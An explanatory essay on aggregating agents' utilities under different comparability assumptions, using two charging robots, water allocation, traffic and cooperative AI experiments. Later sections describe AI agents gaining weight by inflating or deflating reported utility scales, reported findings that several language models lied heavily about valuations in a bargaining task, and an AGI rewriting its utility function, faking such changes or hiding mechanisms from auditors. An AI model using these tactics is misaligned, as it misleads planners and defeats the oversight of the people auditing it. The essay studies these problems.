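Preferences over gambles give the planner only **separate scales**, where each agent's unit and zero can be changed without changing anyone else's. Independence then requires the planner to rank S1 against S2 using only the agents' rewards from those two. For A these are 10 and 6, and a change of unit and zero can turn them into any other two numbers in the same order. The planner can therefore use only the direction of A's preference, and most of what the gambles revealed is lost. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that a rule based on rankings alone must be a dictatorship, meaning that one agent's strict preference always decides, and his theorem applies here too.

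The proof is short for two agents. d'Aspremont and Gevers show that independence and the strong Pareto principle together imply that only the utilities of the outcomes count, not their names. All conflicts in which A prefers one outcome and B the other then look alike to the planner and must have the same result, which cannot be a tie. If (1, 0) tied with (0, 1), then (2, 0.5) would also tie with (0, 1), and therefore with (1, 0), although (2, 0.5) is better for both agents. So the ranking follows the same agent's preference in every conflict. For the two robots, the ranking is either S1, S2, S3 or S3, S2, S1, and the compromise S2 can never come first.

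Shilov and colleagues state the result differently, claiming that no rule satisfies weak Pareto and independence when agents have separate scales. This is too strong, because ranking the schedules by A's utility alone satisfies both axioms and gives the same ranking under every rescaling. The claim becomes correct if we add anonymity as an axiom, but they treat anonymity as optional. The same exception affects their result for the sum, in which every agent has a positive weight. Weak Pareto allows B's weight to be zero, so the result needs strong Pareto to exclude that case.

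To escape dictatorship without comparing agents, the planner can relax independence. Shilov and colleagues let the ranking of two outcomes depend also on the utilities for a third, fixed benchmark that no agent prefers to any other outcome. With three numbers for each agent, the planner can say that A's gain over S4 is 10/6 times as large under S1 as under S2, and this ratio is the same whatever the unit and zero of A's scale. The resulting rule ranks outcomes by the product of the agents' gains over the benchmark, each raised to a positive power. Anonymity makes the powers equal, which gives Nash social welfare, with independence from the agents' scales as one of its axioms. A zero point fixed in advance can replace the benchmark if all utilities are positive. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that a common zero that may itself shift helps the planner no more than separate scales do.

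If the robots' utilities share a common unit, so that the planner can compare gains and losses but not levels, then anonymity, independence and strong Pareto leave only the utilitarian sum. d'Aspremont and Gevers show this by adapting a proof by the mathematician John Milnor, which can be followed using the schedules. S1 gives the robots utilities of 10 and 1, and an imaginary schedule that gives each robot 5.5 has the same total of 11.

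1. Anonymity allows the robots to trade places in S1, which turns it into (1, 10).
2. Since each robot's zero is arbitrary, the planner may subtract 1 from the first robot's utilities and 5.5 from the second's. The pair (1, 10) becomes (0, 4.5), and (5.5, 5.5) becomes (4.5, 0).
3. These two pairs differ only in which robot gets the 4.5, so they must tie, and S1 must tie with the imaginary schedule.
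4. S2 gives each robot 0.5 more than the imaginary schedule, so S2 beats S1.

Maximin cannot satisfy the condition behind step 2. If shifting B's zero point adds 10 to all its utilities, the lowest utilities under S1, S2 and S3 become 10, 6 and 1, and the maximin choice changes from S2 to S1. The sum rises by 10 for every schedule, so S2 still has the highest sum.

**Ordinal levels.** Suppose the planner can tell who is worse off but cannot measure how much anyone gains. The planner then cannot use the sum. Applying a function that leaves 1 and 6 unchanged and raises 10 to 20 to both robots' utilities preserves every comparison of levels, but it changes the totals of S1 and S2 from 11 and 12 to 21 and 12, reversing their order. The minimum still ranks outcomes the same way. Shilov and colleagues list it as the rule for this case, adding in a footnote that it needs a further mild condition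 of equity. Without such a condition, a planner could also rank outcomes by the utility of the best-off agent, or among three agents by that of the middle one.

The exact conditions in d'Aspremont and Gevers are independence, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and minimal equity. Together they lead to leximin, which compares outcomes by their worst-off agent and, if they tie, by the next worst-off. S1 and S3 tie under maximin, with a minimum of 1 each, but leximin prefers S1 because 10 is more than 9. Separability requires that an agent with the same utility for every outcome has no influence on the ranking. Maximin violates it, because a broken robot with a utility of 0 under every schedule would make all the schedules tie. Minimal equity only excludes leximax, which works like leximin but starts with the best-off agent.

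Minimal equity leads to an extreme rule, leximin, although the condition itself looks harmless. Leximin prefers utilities of 2 and 3 to utilities of 1 and 1,000, even though one agent loses 997 so that the other can gain 1. A planner with information only about utility levels cannot tell that the loss is larger than the gain.

**Common unit and zero.** When both kinds of comparison are meaningful, the choice of rule opens up again. Among the rules that Shilov and colleagues describe for this level is a compromise that, written for utilities, ranks outcomes by

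$$(1-\gamma)\,\bar{u} + \gamma \min_i u_i$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the average utility and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 this gives the same ranking as the utilitarian sum, and at 1 it is maximin. In 1977 d'Aspremont and Gevers left open which other rules suit this level of information. Gevers and Robert Deschamps soon found that separability removes most of them. As d'Aspremont and Gevers report in the 2002 survey, the conditions for three or more agents are separability, strong Pareto and a weak symmetry requirement, by which some trade between any two agents leaves the group indifferent. Only leximin, leximax and weighted sums remain, with some freedom in how the weighted sums break ties. So even a planner with full information about levels and gains still has to decide between the total and the worst-off, and the utilities do not settle it.

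Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, adds that the rules possible at this level must still ignore a range of questions about distribution. The α-fairness family from the first section is subject to this limit. At α = 1 it ranks pairs by their product, so it prefers (4, 4), with a product of 16, to (2, 7), with a product of 14. A shared but movable zero permits adding 10 to all four numbers, which changes the products to 196 and 204 and reverses the preference. A designer using the settings between the sum and maximin therefore needs a zero with a fixed meaning.

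Comparability also limits what a planner can conclude from the totals. The sum is 12 under S2 and 11 under S1, but "S2 is 9% better" is meaningless if each robot's zero is arbitrary, because adding 100 to B's utilities changes the sums to 112 and 111. Shilov and colleagues prove that with a common unit, only ratios of differences are meaningful, such as "moving from S3 to S2 gains the group twice as much as moving from S3 to S1". Engineers often summarise a system by its price of anarchy, the total cost when all agents act selfishly divided by the lowest possible total cost. Because this is a ratio of totals, it needs a fixed zero as well as a common unit.

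### Water and traffic

Shilov and colleagues apply the scheme to irrigation first. A planner divides a volume of water $X$ among farmers whose crops, soil and rainfall differ, and has no reliable way to compare what a litre is worth to each of them. That puts the farmers on separate scales and points to the product, with the outcome in which nobody gets water as the benchmark. Anonymity would be out of place, because the farmers hold different water rights. The rights $c_i$ therefore serve as the exponents. If farmer $i$ gains $q_i$ from each unit of water and receives $x_i$ units, the planner maximises

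$$\sum_i c_i \log(q_i x_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i = X.$$

At the best allocation, one more unit of water must add the same amount to this total whoever gets it, so $c_i / x_i$ is equal for all farmers and

$$x_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}\, X.$$

Three farmers with rights of 5, 3 and 2 would get 50%, 30% and 20% of the water. The values $q_i$ do not affect these shares, since they only add the constant $c_i \log q_i$, so a farmer gains nothing by exaggerating the value of water. Maximising the plain sum of $q_i x_i$ would give all the water to the farmer with the highest $q_i$. Many regions already divide water in proportion to rights, and the derivation offers a justification for doing so without knowing anyone's harvest. It assumes that every extra litre is worth as much to a farmer as the last, so the formula would not fit a farmer whose field can absorb only 10% of the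 supply.

In the traffic example, 40 long-distance commuters drive through a junction where 40 short-distance commuters join them, and all 80 then travel the same last stretch, which has a fast link and a slow one. The paper finds a defence for three different levels of comparability:

- If the planner converts delay into money through the value of travel time, there is a common unit, and the planner minimises the total delay cost. It then makes no difference which commuters use the fast link.
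- If the planner counts the delays themselves, on the ground that everyone has 24 hours in a day, there is a common zero as well. The planner can add a penalty for the longest delay, which compensates long-distance drivers on the last stretch for the time they have already lost.
- If long-distance commuters have chosen large homes over short journeys, the planner may regard the two groups' delays as impossible to compare. The criterion is then the product of the time each commuter saves relative to traffic without any control.

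The roads and the commuters are the same in all three cases, and only the planner's view of which comparisons are legitimate changes. Shilov and colleagues accept that politics and social agreement may properly settle this. They even suggest choosing a criterion first and then collecting the information it needs. That is sensible advice for an engineer, but it weakens the idea that the criterion follows from the facts about comparability, because a planner who already favours long-distance commuters can find a respectable reason to count raw delays.

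### Agents trained on different criteria

Choosing a criterion is harder still when nobody chooses for the whole group. In 2021, Stastny and colleagues studied agents that are trained separately by two owners, each using their own criterion, and that meet only afterwards. In their simplest game, two players must choose the same option. If both choose B, they receive 4 and 1. If both choose S, they receive 2 each, and if their choices differ, both receive 0. Three criteria, each based on a recognised principle, select different outcomes. The sum of payoffs is higher for B (5 against 4), and the minimum is higher for S (2 against 1). The product of expected payoffs is highest when the players use a shared coin toss to decide between B and S, which gives them expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5.

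The experiments used a repeated version of this game and a more complex one, in which two players move around a grid and collect coins. The players must work together to pick up some of the coins, and these benefit one player more than the other. Each remaining coin is available to only one player. Always collecting the shared coins gives the highest total, while a more equal division lets the disadvantaged player take some of its own coins. For comparison, the researchers included two games that each have a single obvious way to cooperate, one of them the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

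One of the two training methods takes a welfare criterion as input and trains a cooperative policy that maximises the criterion and a punishment policy that minimises the other player's reward. The agent switches to the punishment policy when it detects that its partner has stopped cooperating. The criterion was either the utilitarian sum or an inequity-averse version of it, which subtracts a penalty for differences between the players' recent rewards. Stastny and colleagues then paired agents from separate training runs and scored each pair by whichever criterion gave it the higher score. A score of 1 means the pair did as well as possible by at least one of the two criteria, and 0 means cooperation failed completely.

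In the games with one obvious form of cooperation, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the other two games, pairs with the same criterion did slightly worse than agents trained together, and pairs with different criteria did much worse. In the coin game, some agents mistook a partner's fair-minded behaviour for defection and punished it.

Stastny and colleagues also built a flexible agent that accepts either criterion. If it notices that its partner is following the other one, it picks a criterion again at random, and it punishes only behaviour that fits neither. The scores for the coin game, with one player's criterion in the rows and the other's in the columns, were:

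| | Sum | Inequity-averse | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The two pairings of players with different criteria scored 0.12 and 0.92, so such a difference does not always prevent cooperation. The scores probably differ because the shared coins favour one player. If that player wants to maximise the sum of rewards and its partner wants equality, each demands the arrangement that benefits itself. If the criteria are swapped, each will accept less than the other would give it, so they have little reason for conflict.

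Owners who choose a criterion out of self-interest tend to produce the bad pairing. In the simple game, the first player's owner would choose the sum, which brings 4 instead of 2, and the second player's owner would choose the minimum, which brings 2 instead of 1. If both agents insist, both get 0, and either would have done better by giving in. Making one agent flexible raises the score of the failing pair in the coin game from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent is flexible. But a flexible agent follows whatever criterion a stubborn partner prefers, so each owner would rather the other side's agent be the flexible one. Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off between cooperating reliably and avoiding exploitation as fundamental. Their experiments made agreement easier than it would be in practice, because each agent knew the other's reward function exactly.

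With that knowledge in doubt, the owners could argue about scales as well as criteria. Multiplying the second player's payoffs in the simple game by four gives 4 and 4 for option B, and 2 and 8 for option S. S now has the higher sum, 10 to 8, and B has the higher minimum, 4 to 2. The first player's owner should now argue for the minimum and the second player's owner for the sum, although neither player's preferences have changed.

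## How a larger scale buys weight in a utilitarian sum

Suppose the planner at the charging station has settled on the utilitarian sum and adds up whatever numbers the robots supply. A multiplies all its utilities by a positive number $k$, and B multiplies all of its own by $m$. The totals are then

$$S1:\; 10k + m \qquad S2:\; 6k + 6m \qquad S3:\; k + 9m$$

and 0 for S4. Dividing every total by $m$ leaves their order unchanged, so the choice of schedule depends only on the ratio $k/m$. If both robots inflate their utilities a thousandfold, nothing happens.

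S2 has a higher total than S1 as long as $4k < 5m$, and a higher total than S3 as long as $5k > 3m$. It therefore wins while $k/m$ lies between 0.6 and 1.25, with S1 winning above that range and S3 below it. With $m$ fixed at 1, the totals are:

| $k/m$ | S1 | S2 | S3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 | 9.5 | S3 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 9.6 | 9.6 | S2 and S3 tie |
| 1 | 11 | 12 | 10 | S2 |
| 1.25 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 10.25 | S1 and S2 tie |
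| 2 | 21 | 18 | 11 | S1 |
| 10 | 101 | 66 | 19 | S1 |

In a move from S2 to S1, A gains 4 and B loses 5, so the planner makes the move once a unit of A's utility counts more than 1.25 times as much as a unit of B's. A therefore needs to exaggerate its utilities by just over 25%. To get S3, B needs to exaggerate by just over 67%, because in a move from S2 to S3 B gains only 3 and A loses 5. A 25% difference in scale can easily arise by accident. For a robot that receives a reward of 1 per step forever, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.92 increases the return from 10 to 12.5.

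Once the ratio passes 1.25, the planner ranks the four schedules exactly as A does, and B has no influence. Other sets of schedules may need a higher ratio. If a fifth schedule were worth 10.1 to A and nothing to B, the planner would prefer it to S1 only when $k/m$ exceeded 10. Choosing it would take away everything B gets under S1 to give A an extra 0.1. For any finite list of outcomes, some ratio is high enough to make A a dictator, with B deciding only between outcomes that A values equally. Adding more agents raises the ratio A needs, but a high enough ratio still gives A control. Against ten honest robots with B's utilities, A needs a multiplier above 12.5 to control the ranking of the original four schedules.

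A larger multiplier can never hurt A. Suppose the planner picks outcome $x$ when A's multiplier is $k$ and outcome $y$ when it is the larger number $k'$. Since $x$ won the first time and $y$ the second,

$$k\,u_A(x) + m\,u_B(x) \;\ge\; k\,u_A(y) + m\,u_B(y),$$
$$k'\,u_A(y) + m\,u_B(y) \;\ge\; k'\,u_A(x) + m\,u_B(x).$$

Adding the two lines and cancelling B's terms leaves $(k' - k)\,(u_A(y) - u_A(x)) \ge 0$, so $y$ gives A at least as much utility as $x$. A can therefore inflate its utilities safely without knowing anything about B.

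Adding a constant to its utilities gives an agent no extra weight in the sum. If A adds 1,000 to each of its utilities, the totals for the four schedules become 1,011, 1,012, 1,010 and 1,000, and S2 still leads S1 by 1. Potential-based shaping is also harmless, but a bonus for every step can change what the robot prefers.

### A race without an equilibrium

If the planner sets no limit on the multipliers, each robot can always shift the ratio in its own favor. A can get S1 by choosing $k$ above $1.25m$, whatever $m$ B has chosen, and B can get S3 by choosing $m$ above $k/0.6$, whatever $k$ A has chosen. There is therefore no equilibrium, meaning a pair of multipliers at which neither robot could do better by changing only its own. B would gain by raising $m$ when S1 wins, A would gain by raising $k$ when S3 wins, and either would gain by raising its own multiplier when S2 wins.

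Choosing the multipliers at random does not produce an equilibrium either. A can bring its expected utility as close to 10 as it likes by picking a $k$ large enough to outweigh nearly every $m$ B might draw. A would therefore have to get 10 in any equilibrium, and B would have to get 9 by the same reasoning, but no schedule gives A 10 and B 9.

Without an equilibrium, the winner depends on details outside the theory. If the robots report in turn, the last to report wins. If they report at the same moment, the result may depend on the software. The usual 64-bit format for decimal numbers stops at about $1.8 \times 10^{308}$, and totals above that limit become "infinity", so the planner can no longer distinguish S1, S2 and S3.

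The race is also bad for both robots if each is equally likely to win it, since both do better under S2 than with a coin toss between S1 and S3. Before the race starts, both owners therefore have a reason to accept a cap or a common rule for rescaling the reports. Once such a rule binds A but not B, B's owner has a strong reason to break it.

### False reports

The simplest way for A to get a larger multiplier is to report 100, 60, 10 and 0 when its reward function gives 10, 6, 1 and 0. An auditor who can read the code, or run the robot's policy and add up the rewards, will find the difference. It can't be detected from the report alone, because multiplying every value by ten leaves the report internally consistent. The report still places S2 60% of the way from S4 to S1, and A would confirm that figure in any test with gambles.

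A's inflated report is false only if the planner has fixed a unit in advance, for example by asking for expected return under the deployed reward function with a stated discount factor and horizon. Without such a rule, the values 100, 60, 10 and 0 describe A's preferences accurately.

There appears to be no published experiment that directly tests whether AI agents inflate their rewards when a planner adds them up. The nearest is a bargaining task that Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, gave to six language models. Two copies of the same model divided 100 tokens. Each copy had a private valuation, such as 1 or 80, and after three rounds of discussion it stated a valuation $s_i$ with practically no upper limit. Its share was

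$$100 \cdot \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}.$$

This rule shares the tokens in proportion to the agents' stated values, whereas a utilitarian planner would give all of them to whichever agent stated the higher value. But in both cases the allocation depends only on the ratio of the stated values, and each agent gains by raising its own.

Zaman and colleagues counted a statement as a lie if it exceeded the true valuation by more than 10%. The size of the lies varied widely between models. The share that exceeded the true valuation by more than 200 points was 6% for Claude Opus 4.7, 1% for Llama 3.3 70B, and between 76% and 100% for the other four models, listed in the paper as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. (The software identifiers that the paper gives for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro belong to older models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2.) When the instructions described misrepresentation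 as a legitimate tactic, some statements reached $10^{12}$, the highest value the software allowed.

In one conversation, two copies of Claude Opus 4.7 had true valuations of 1 and 80. Honest statements would have given them about 1 and 99 tokens. The copy with the higher valuation remarked that proportional inflation "just cancels out". It refused to misstate its own valuation but proposed that its partner state 80. They agreed that both would state 80, so each received 50 tokens.

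A penalty large enough to make every lie a loss almost stopped the five models that reason before answering from lying, but it barely changed Llama 3.3 70B, the only model that does not reason first. The penalty seems to have been the same for small and large lies, which may explain the extreme statements, since an agent that has decided to lie then has no reason to stop at double its true valuation. A plain instruction to be honest also kept the rate of lying below 5% for every model, but in practice the owner writes the instructions and benefits from the lie.

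These results show that several language models will exaggerate a number freely when a rule rewards them for it. The models have not been tested with utilities for several outcomes, or with preferences that come from training rather than a prompt. Each model also played only against itself. An auditor should not rely on a model's honesty in another task either. Zaman and colleagues ranked the models by how often they manipulated in each of five tasks, and the rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.055.

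Manipulating a ranking takes more skill than multiplying utilities in a sum, which carries no risk of leaving the agent worse off. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studies procedures that pair agents with partners using ranked lists. The agents sometimes submitted false rankings to procedures that reward false rankings. Under one of these procedures, EADA, the false ranking often left the agent worse off, even when a well-chosen one would have helped.

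The gain from exaggerating also depends on how scarce the resource is. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026) models agents that exaggerate their needs to a planner whose rule assumes honesty. They have the most to gain at intermediate levels of supply. When the resource is abundant, everyone gets their full demand, just as A and B would not have to compete if the building had two charging stations. When the resource is very scarce, the rule limits what even agents with high reported demands receive. A plain sum does not limit how much one agent may take from the rest, even under scarcity.

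### Agents that change their own utility function

An agent can also enlarge its scale by rewriting its utility function so that the larger numbers are true. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) consider when an artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to do most kinds of intellectual work, would make such a change. Usually it would protect its goals. A machine that wants paperclips, for example, would judge a switch to wanting thumbtacks by the number of paperclips that would result, and would decide against it.

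The exception arises when other agents notice that an agent has changed its own utility function and respond to the change. Miller and colleagues give three conditions for this: the agent expects to do better by the standard of its old utility function, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function. In one of their examples, two agents negotiate over 100 dollars and get nothing if they disagree. An agent that has made itself hate any share below 80 dollars will probably get 80, but if both agents have done this, both get nothing.

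Miller and colleagues do not discuss changes of scale, but such changes easily meet their conditions. Suppose the planner reads each robot's utility function directly, and A multiplies its own by ten. The planner then switches from S2, which is worth 6 under A's old utility function, to S1, which is worth 10. That gain of 4 is A's reason for the change. A does not value the larger numbers themselves, so this differs from wireheading, in which a system tampers with its own reward signal to get a high reading.

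In the cases that Miller and colleagues describe, the modified agent will sometimes act against its original goals. The agent would therefore prefer to fake the change, or to plant a hidden mechanism that later restores the old goals, so other agents must look for evidence that is hard to fake. But multiplying A's utility function by a positive number does not change which actions are best under it, so A can make the change sincerely and keep it forever. A also avoids the danger that the two stubborn negotiators face, because the planner will still choose one of the schedules that let the robots work.

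Few present systems could do this. The reward function is normally part of training software that the agent cannot edit, and a deployed policy need not contain it. An agent could do it if it wrote the training code for its successor, or if it stored explicit utilities and could modify its own files.

An audit of the code would find nothing wrong, because the agent's report matches its utility function. Miller and colleagues suggest that agents could submit their code to a trusted program that discloses only their utility functions. Such a program would expose a false report but certify a modified utility function as genuine. An auditor would need an earlier copy of the code, or a log of edits that the agent could not alter, to discover the change. Even then, the auditor would know only that the numbers had once been smaller, not whether the smaller numbers were right.

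### Owners who build in larger numbers

The owner can also choose a large scale from the start, by training the robot on rewards of 100 where another owner would have used 10. The robot then reports its utilities truthfully and never modifies anything. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) provides a framework for such cases. In a delegation game, several people, called principals, each hand their decisions to an agent, and the agents then interact. The principals and agents have separate utility functions.

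To compare a principal's preferences with those of the agent, Sourbut and colleagues first remove the arbitrary zero and unit from each utility function. They subtract a constant and divide by the function's magnitude, a measure of how widely its values are spread. If the two normalised functions are the same, the agent is perfectly aligned with its principal. The magnitudes return in the calibration ratio

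$$r_i = \frac{\hat{m}_i}{m_i},$$

where $\hat{m}_i$ is the magnitude of the principal's utility function and $m_i$ that of the agent's. A ratio of 0.1 means that the agent's numbers are ten times as large as those of the person it represents.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that if perfectly aligned, fully capable agents maximise the sum of their own utilities, the outcome is Pareto optimal for the principals. However, it is guaranteed to maximise the principals' total utility only if the calibration ratio is the same for every principal-agent pair.

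The two robots show why. Suppose their owners' utilities are the familiar ones, but A's owner has trained A on numbers ten times as large. The ratios are 0.1 for A and 1 for B, and both robots are perfectly aligned. Together they choose S1, with a total of 101. To find what the owners have lost by not getting S2, multiply each robot's difference in utility between the two schedules by its ratio:

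$$0.1 \times (60 - 100) + 1 \times (6 - 1) = -4 + 5 = 1.$$

The owners' total is 11 instead of 12, although neither robot has lied or disobeyed.

In a worked example from the paper, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a scenic route along the beach. The first passenger's utilities run from 2 to 4 and the second's from 0 to 6, but both cars have utilities from 0 to 6. The magnitudes are therefore 1 and 3 for the passengers and 3 for each car, so the ratios are 1/3 and 1 (the paper prints them the other way round). A unit of utility for the first car stands for only a third of a unit for its passenger. A manufacturer that installed cars with the same range of rewards for every customer would produce the same effect, even without intending to.

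Sourbut and colleagues also simulated 100,000 games, mostly with four players, and compared equal calibration ratios with cases in which one player's ratio was 1.4 or 2. Unequal ratios led to extra losses for the principals, even when the agents were perfectly aligned and had maximized their own total. The losses came from trades that raised the agents' total but lowered the principals' total. If all the agents have identical preferences, no such trades exist, so the calibration ratios do not matter.

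"Agent welfare" is harder to define for machines, because an artificial agent may have no wellbeing, and its utility function may represent only the preferences built into its behaviour, in an arbitrary unit. Sourbut and colleagues therefore treat the sum of the agents' utilities mainly as a description of how the agents trade one agent's gain against another's loss. The trade-off rates could come from the principals' instructions, exchange rates between goods or the productivity of some resource, none of which needs to be fair. A designer could require every agent to have the same scale as its principal, making all the ratios 1, but Sourbut and colleagues do not insist on this.

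They also leave aside how principals would respond to one another's choice of agent. If the agents maximise a plain sum, each owner gains by training an agent with a larger reward scale than the other side's, so owners would compete to inflate scales in training instead of in reports. This competition would probably escalate more slowly, since an owner has to guess the rival's scale before the agents meet, and changing their own agent's scale later may mean retraining it.

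An auditor of such a robot would find that the report, the code and the training records all agree. Large rewards in the code don't prove bad intent, because engineers often rescale rewards to make training more stable. The only remaining check is to compare the robot's numbers with its owner's real stakes. But the owner's utilities also have no natural unit, so the auditor needs outside evidence of how much the charger is worth to each owner.

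### What an agent's own behaviour can reveal

If a robot always takes its best action, an auditor cannot work out the scale of its rewards by watching it instead of relying on reports or code. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that optimal behaviour determines the reward function only up to the transformations that preserve which policies are optimal, and multiplication by a positive number is one of them. Miller and colleagues expect an agent's actions to reveal its utility function, which is plausible for what the agent wants, but optimal actions do not reveal the scale.

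If an agent's choices are noisy, an auditor who watches them before and after a change in its utility scale can notice the change. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses among its actions with the logistic noise of the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose A's noise level $\sigma$ is 4. The utility gap between S1 and S2 is also 4, so A picks S1 in about 73% of its choices between the two. If A multiplies its utilities by ten and $\sigma$ stays at 4, the gap is ten times the noise level, and A picks S2 only about once in 22,000 choices.

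For this kind of agent, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that an observer who knows the noise level can determine the reward function except for potential-based shaping and the way a reward is spread over the possible next states when its average stays the same. Neither exception covers multiplying the reward by a constant, so the observer can determine the reward's scale. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* confirms the result.

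The auditor has to know the noise level, though. If A multiplies both its utilities and $\sigma$ by 10, raising $\sigma$ from 4 to 40, its choices stay the same, and in many programs the owner controls the noise level. Some kinds of randomness contain no information about scale. A robot that takes a random action 5% of the time and its best action otherwise will behave the same way whatever the size of its rewards.

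Inflating only some of an agent's rewards is easier to detect. Suppose A's reward function also includes a penalty for collisions, and its owner multiplies only the rewards for charging. A will then accept a greater risk of collision to reach the charger, which an auditor can observe and the owner may regret. To avoid detection, the owner has to multiply every part of the reward function by the same number.

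If the agent is a language model, an auditor could also ask about its preferences, but the agent may seem more considerate in its answers than it is when it negotiates. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences estimated from questionnaire-like choice tasks with preferences inferred from the same models' decisions in strategic games. The models gave more weight to their partner's payoff and to environmental outcomes in the choice tasks than in the games.

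### When larger numbers deserve weight

A utilitarian can reply that adding utilities is meant to be sensitive to scale. Suppose A carries blood samples for a hospital laboratory and B delivers office post, and a missed charge matters ten times as much in A's case as the original numbers suggest. Then 100, 60, 10 and 0 are the right numbers, and S1 is the right schedule. A planner who shrank A's utilities until they matched B's would delay blood tests for the sake of the post. On this view, a robot that inflates its numbers is supplying bad data, which is not an argument against adding utilities.

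The reply holds only if the ratio $k/m$ has a correct value. If it has none, the planner has no grounds to object to A's larger numbers and no justification for the plain sum of 12 under S2. Anyone who uses the sum and condemns inflation has to say what the common unit is.

In Sourbut and colleagues' example of the two cars, the first passenger's utilities are a third the size of the second's. They suggest that the first passenger's preferences may matter less or, if the passengers can transfer utility to each other, that a unit may be cheaper for the first. We cannot tell from the numbers alone which reading is right.

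To show that A's larger numbers reflect larger stakes, its owner would need evidence that doesn't depend on A's utility function. Records of delayed blood tests would help, as would a contract that makes the owner pay for late deliveries. The planner would need comparable evidence for B, and would have to decide how many late letters are as bad as one late blood test. That is a moral judgement, but both owners can see it and argue about it.

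The evidence should also come from a source that does not gain from a high figure, and preferably from before the dispute. A reward function that A's owner published a year before B arrived is more credible than one revised the previous night. A's claim is also more believable if the owner has repeatedly given up paid work to keep A charged than if the owner has let it sit idle with an empty battery, although a rich owner can afford such sacrifices more easily.

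The planner could instead charge agents for the numbers they report. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao and Zhang, 2026) places language-model agents in the Kelly mechanism, which divides a resource in proportion to the agents' bids, much as the token game divides tokens in proportion to stated valuations. But in the Kelly mechanism each agent has to pay its bid, so a bid of $10^{12}$ would cost far more than the resource could be worth.

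## Maximin and the incentive to report a smaller scale

Maximin looks only at the lowest utility under each schedule, so a robot gains influence by appearing badly off. Suppose A multiplies its utilities by $k$ and B reports honestly. The smallest utilities are then

$$S1:\; \min(10k, 1) \qquad S2:\; \min(6k, 6) \qquad S3:\; \min(k, 9)$$

and 0 for S4.

| $k$ | S1 | S2 | S3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
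| 10 | 1 | 6 | 9 | S3 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 | S2 and S3 tie |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | S2 |
| 1/6 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 | S1 and S2 tie |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | S1 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.01 | S1 |

If A inflates its utilities by a factor $k$, the minimums under S1 and S2 stay at 1 and 6, because B's utilities set them. The minimum under S3 is set by A's utility of 1, so it rises with $k$. Once $k$ exceeds 6, the planner picks S3, A's worst agreement, which is worth 1 to A instead of 6. Under the utilitarian sum, the same lie would have won A its favourite schedule.

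If A deflates its utilities, the minimum under S2 becomes $6k$, while the minimum under S1 stays at B's utility of 1 until $k$ drops below 0.1. Maximin therefore chooses S1 when $6k < 1$, or $k < 1/6$. When $k$ is below 0.1, A has the lowest reported utility under all three agreements, so the planner ranks them exactly as A does.

As long as all utilities are zero or positive, shrinking them further never hurts A, except perhaps through the way the planner breaks ties. B has the same incentive and gets S3 by multiplying its own utilities by less than 1/6. If both robots shrink their utilities, only the ratio of their multipliers matters, and there is no equilibrium, just as under the sum. The multipliers fall towards zero instead of growing towards infinity, until the software rounds the smallest numbers to zero and all the schedules tie.

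In this example, maximin tolerates accidental differences in scale better than the sum does. It selects S2 whenever the ratio of A's scale to B's is between 1/6 and 6, whereas the sum does so only between 0.6 and 1.25. But adding honest agents doesn't protect maximin against manipulation. Against ten robots with B's utilities, A needed a multiplier above 12.5 to control the choice under the sum. Under maximin, A still needs only a multiplier below 1/6, because ten agents with a utility of 6 have the same minimum as one.

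A can also appear badly off by moving its zero point. If it subtracts 5.5 from all its utilities, they become 4.5, 0.5, −4.5 and −5.5. The minimum is now 1 under S1, 0.5 under S2, −4.5 under S3 and −5.5 under S4, so S1 wins. Subtracting any number greater than 5 makes S1 win, but would not change the ranking by sum. A's owner could build the shift into the reward function through potential-based shaping, with a potential of 5.5 in the starting state, without changing A's behaviour.

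The zero point also determines whether an agent gains by reporting a larger or a smaller scale. If A's rewards are all penalties, its utilities are negative, and multiplying them by ten makes A look worse off, so A gains by inflating its scale. The planner can undo a constant shift in the reports by counting each robot's gain over S4, since subtracting A's reported −5.5 from its other numbers restores 10, 6 and 1. This does not prevent agents from misreporting their scale.

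### Leximin

Leximin differs from maximin only when the minimums are exactly tied, in which case it compares the next worst-off agents. At $k = 6$, S2 gives the robots 36 and 6, and S3 gives them 6 and 9. Both have a minimum of 6, so leximin compares 36 with 9 and chooses S2. It also chooses S2 at $k = 1/6$. With a slightly smaller $k$ it chooses S1, as maximin does, so the incentive to deflate is the same.

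Under leximin, A controls the decision if it reports 0.001, 0.0006, 0.0001 and 0, but has no influence if it reports 0 for every schedule. In that case all the minimums are 0, and leximin breaks the tie using B's utilities, which favour S3.

It is easier to get agents to report honestly when their preferences don't vary in strength. Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution*, point to earlier proofs that leximin is strategyproof in several settings where each agent finds an outcome either acceptable or not. They also mention a truthful way of dividing a cake when each agent values each part at either zero or a single constant shared by all agents. In these cases the problem's definition fixes a common scale, so no agent can report a smaller one.

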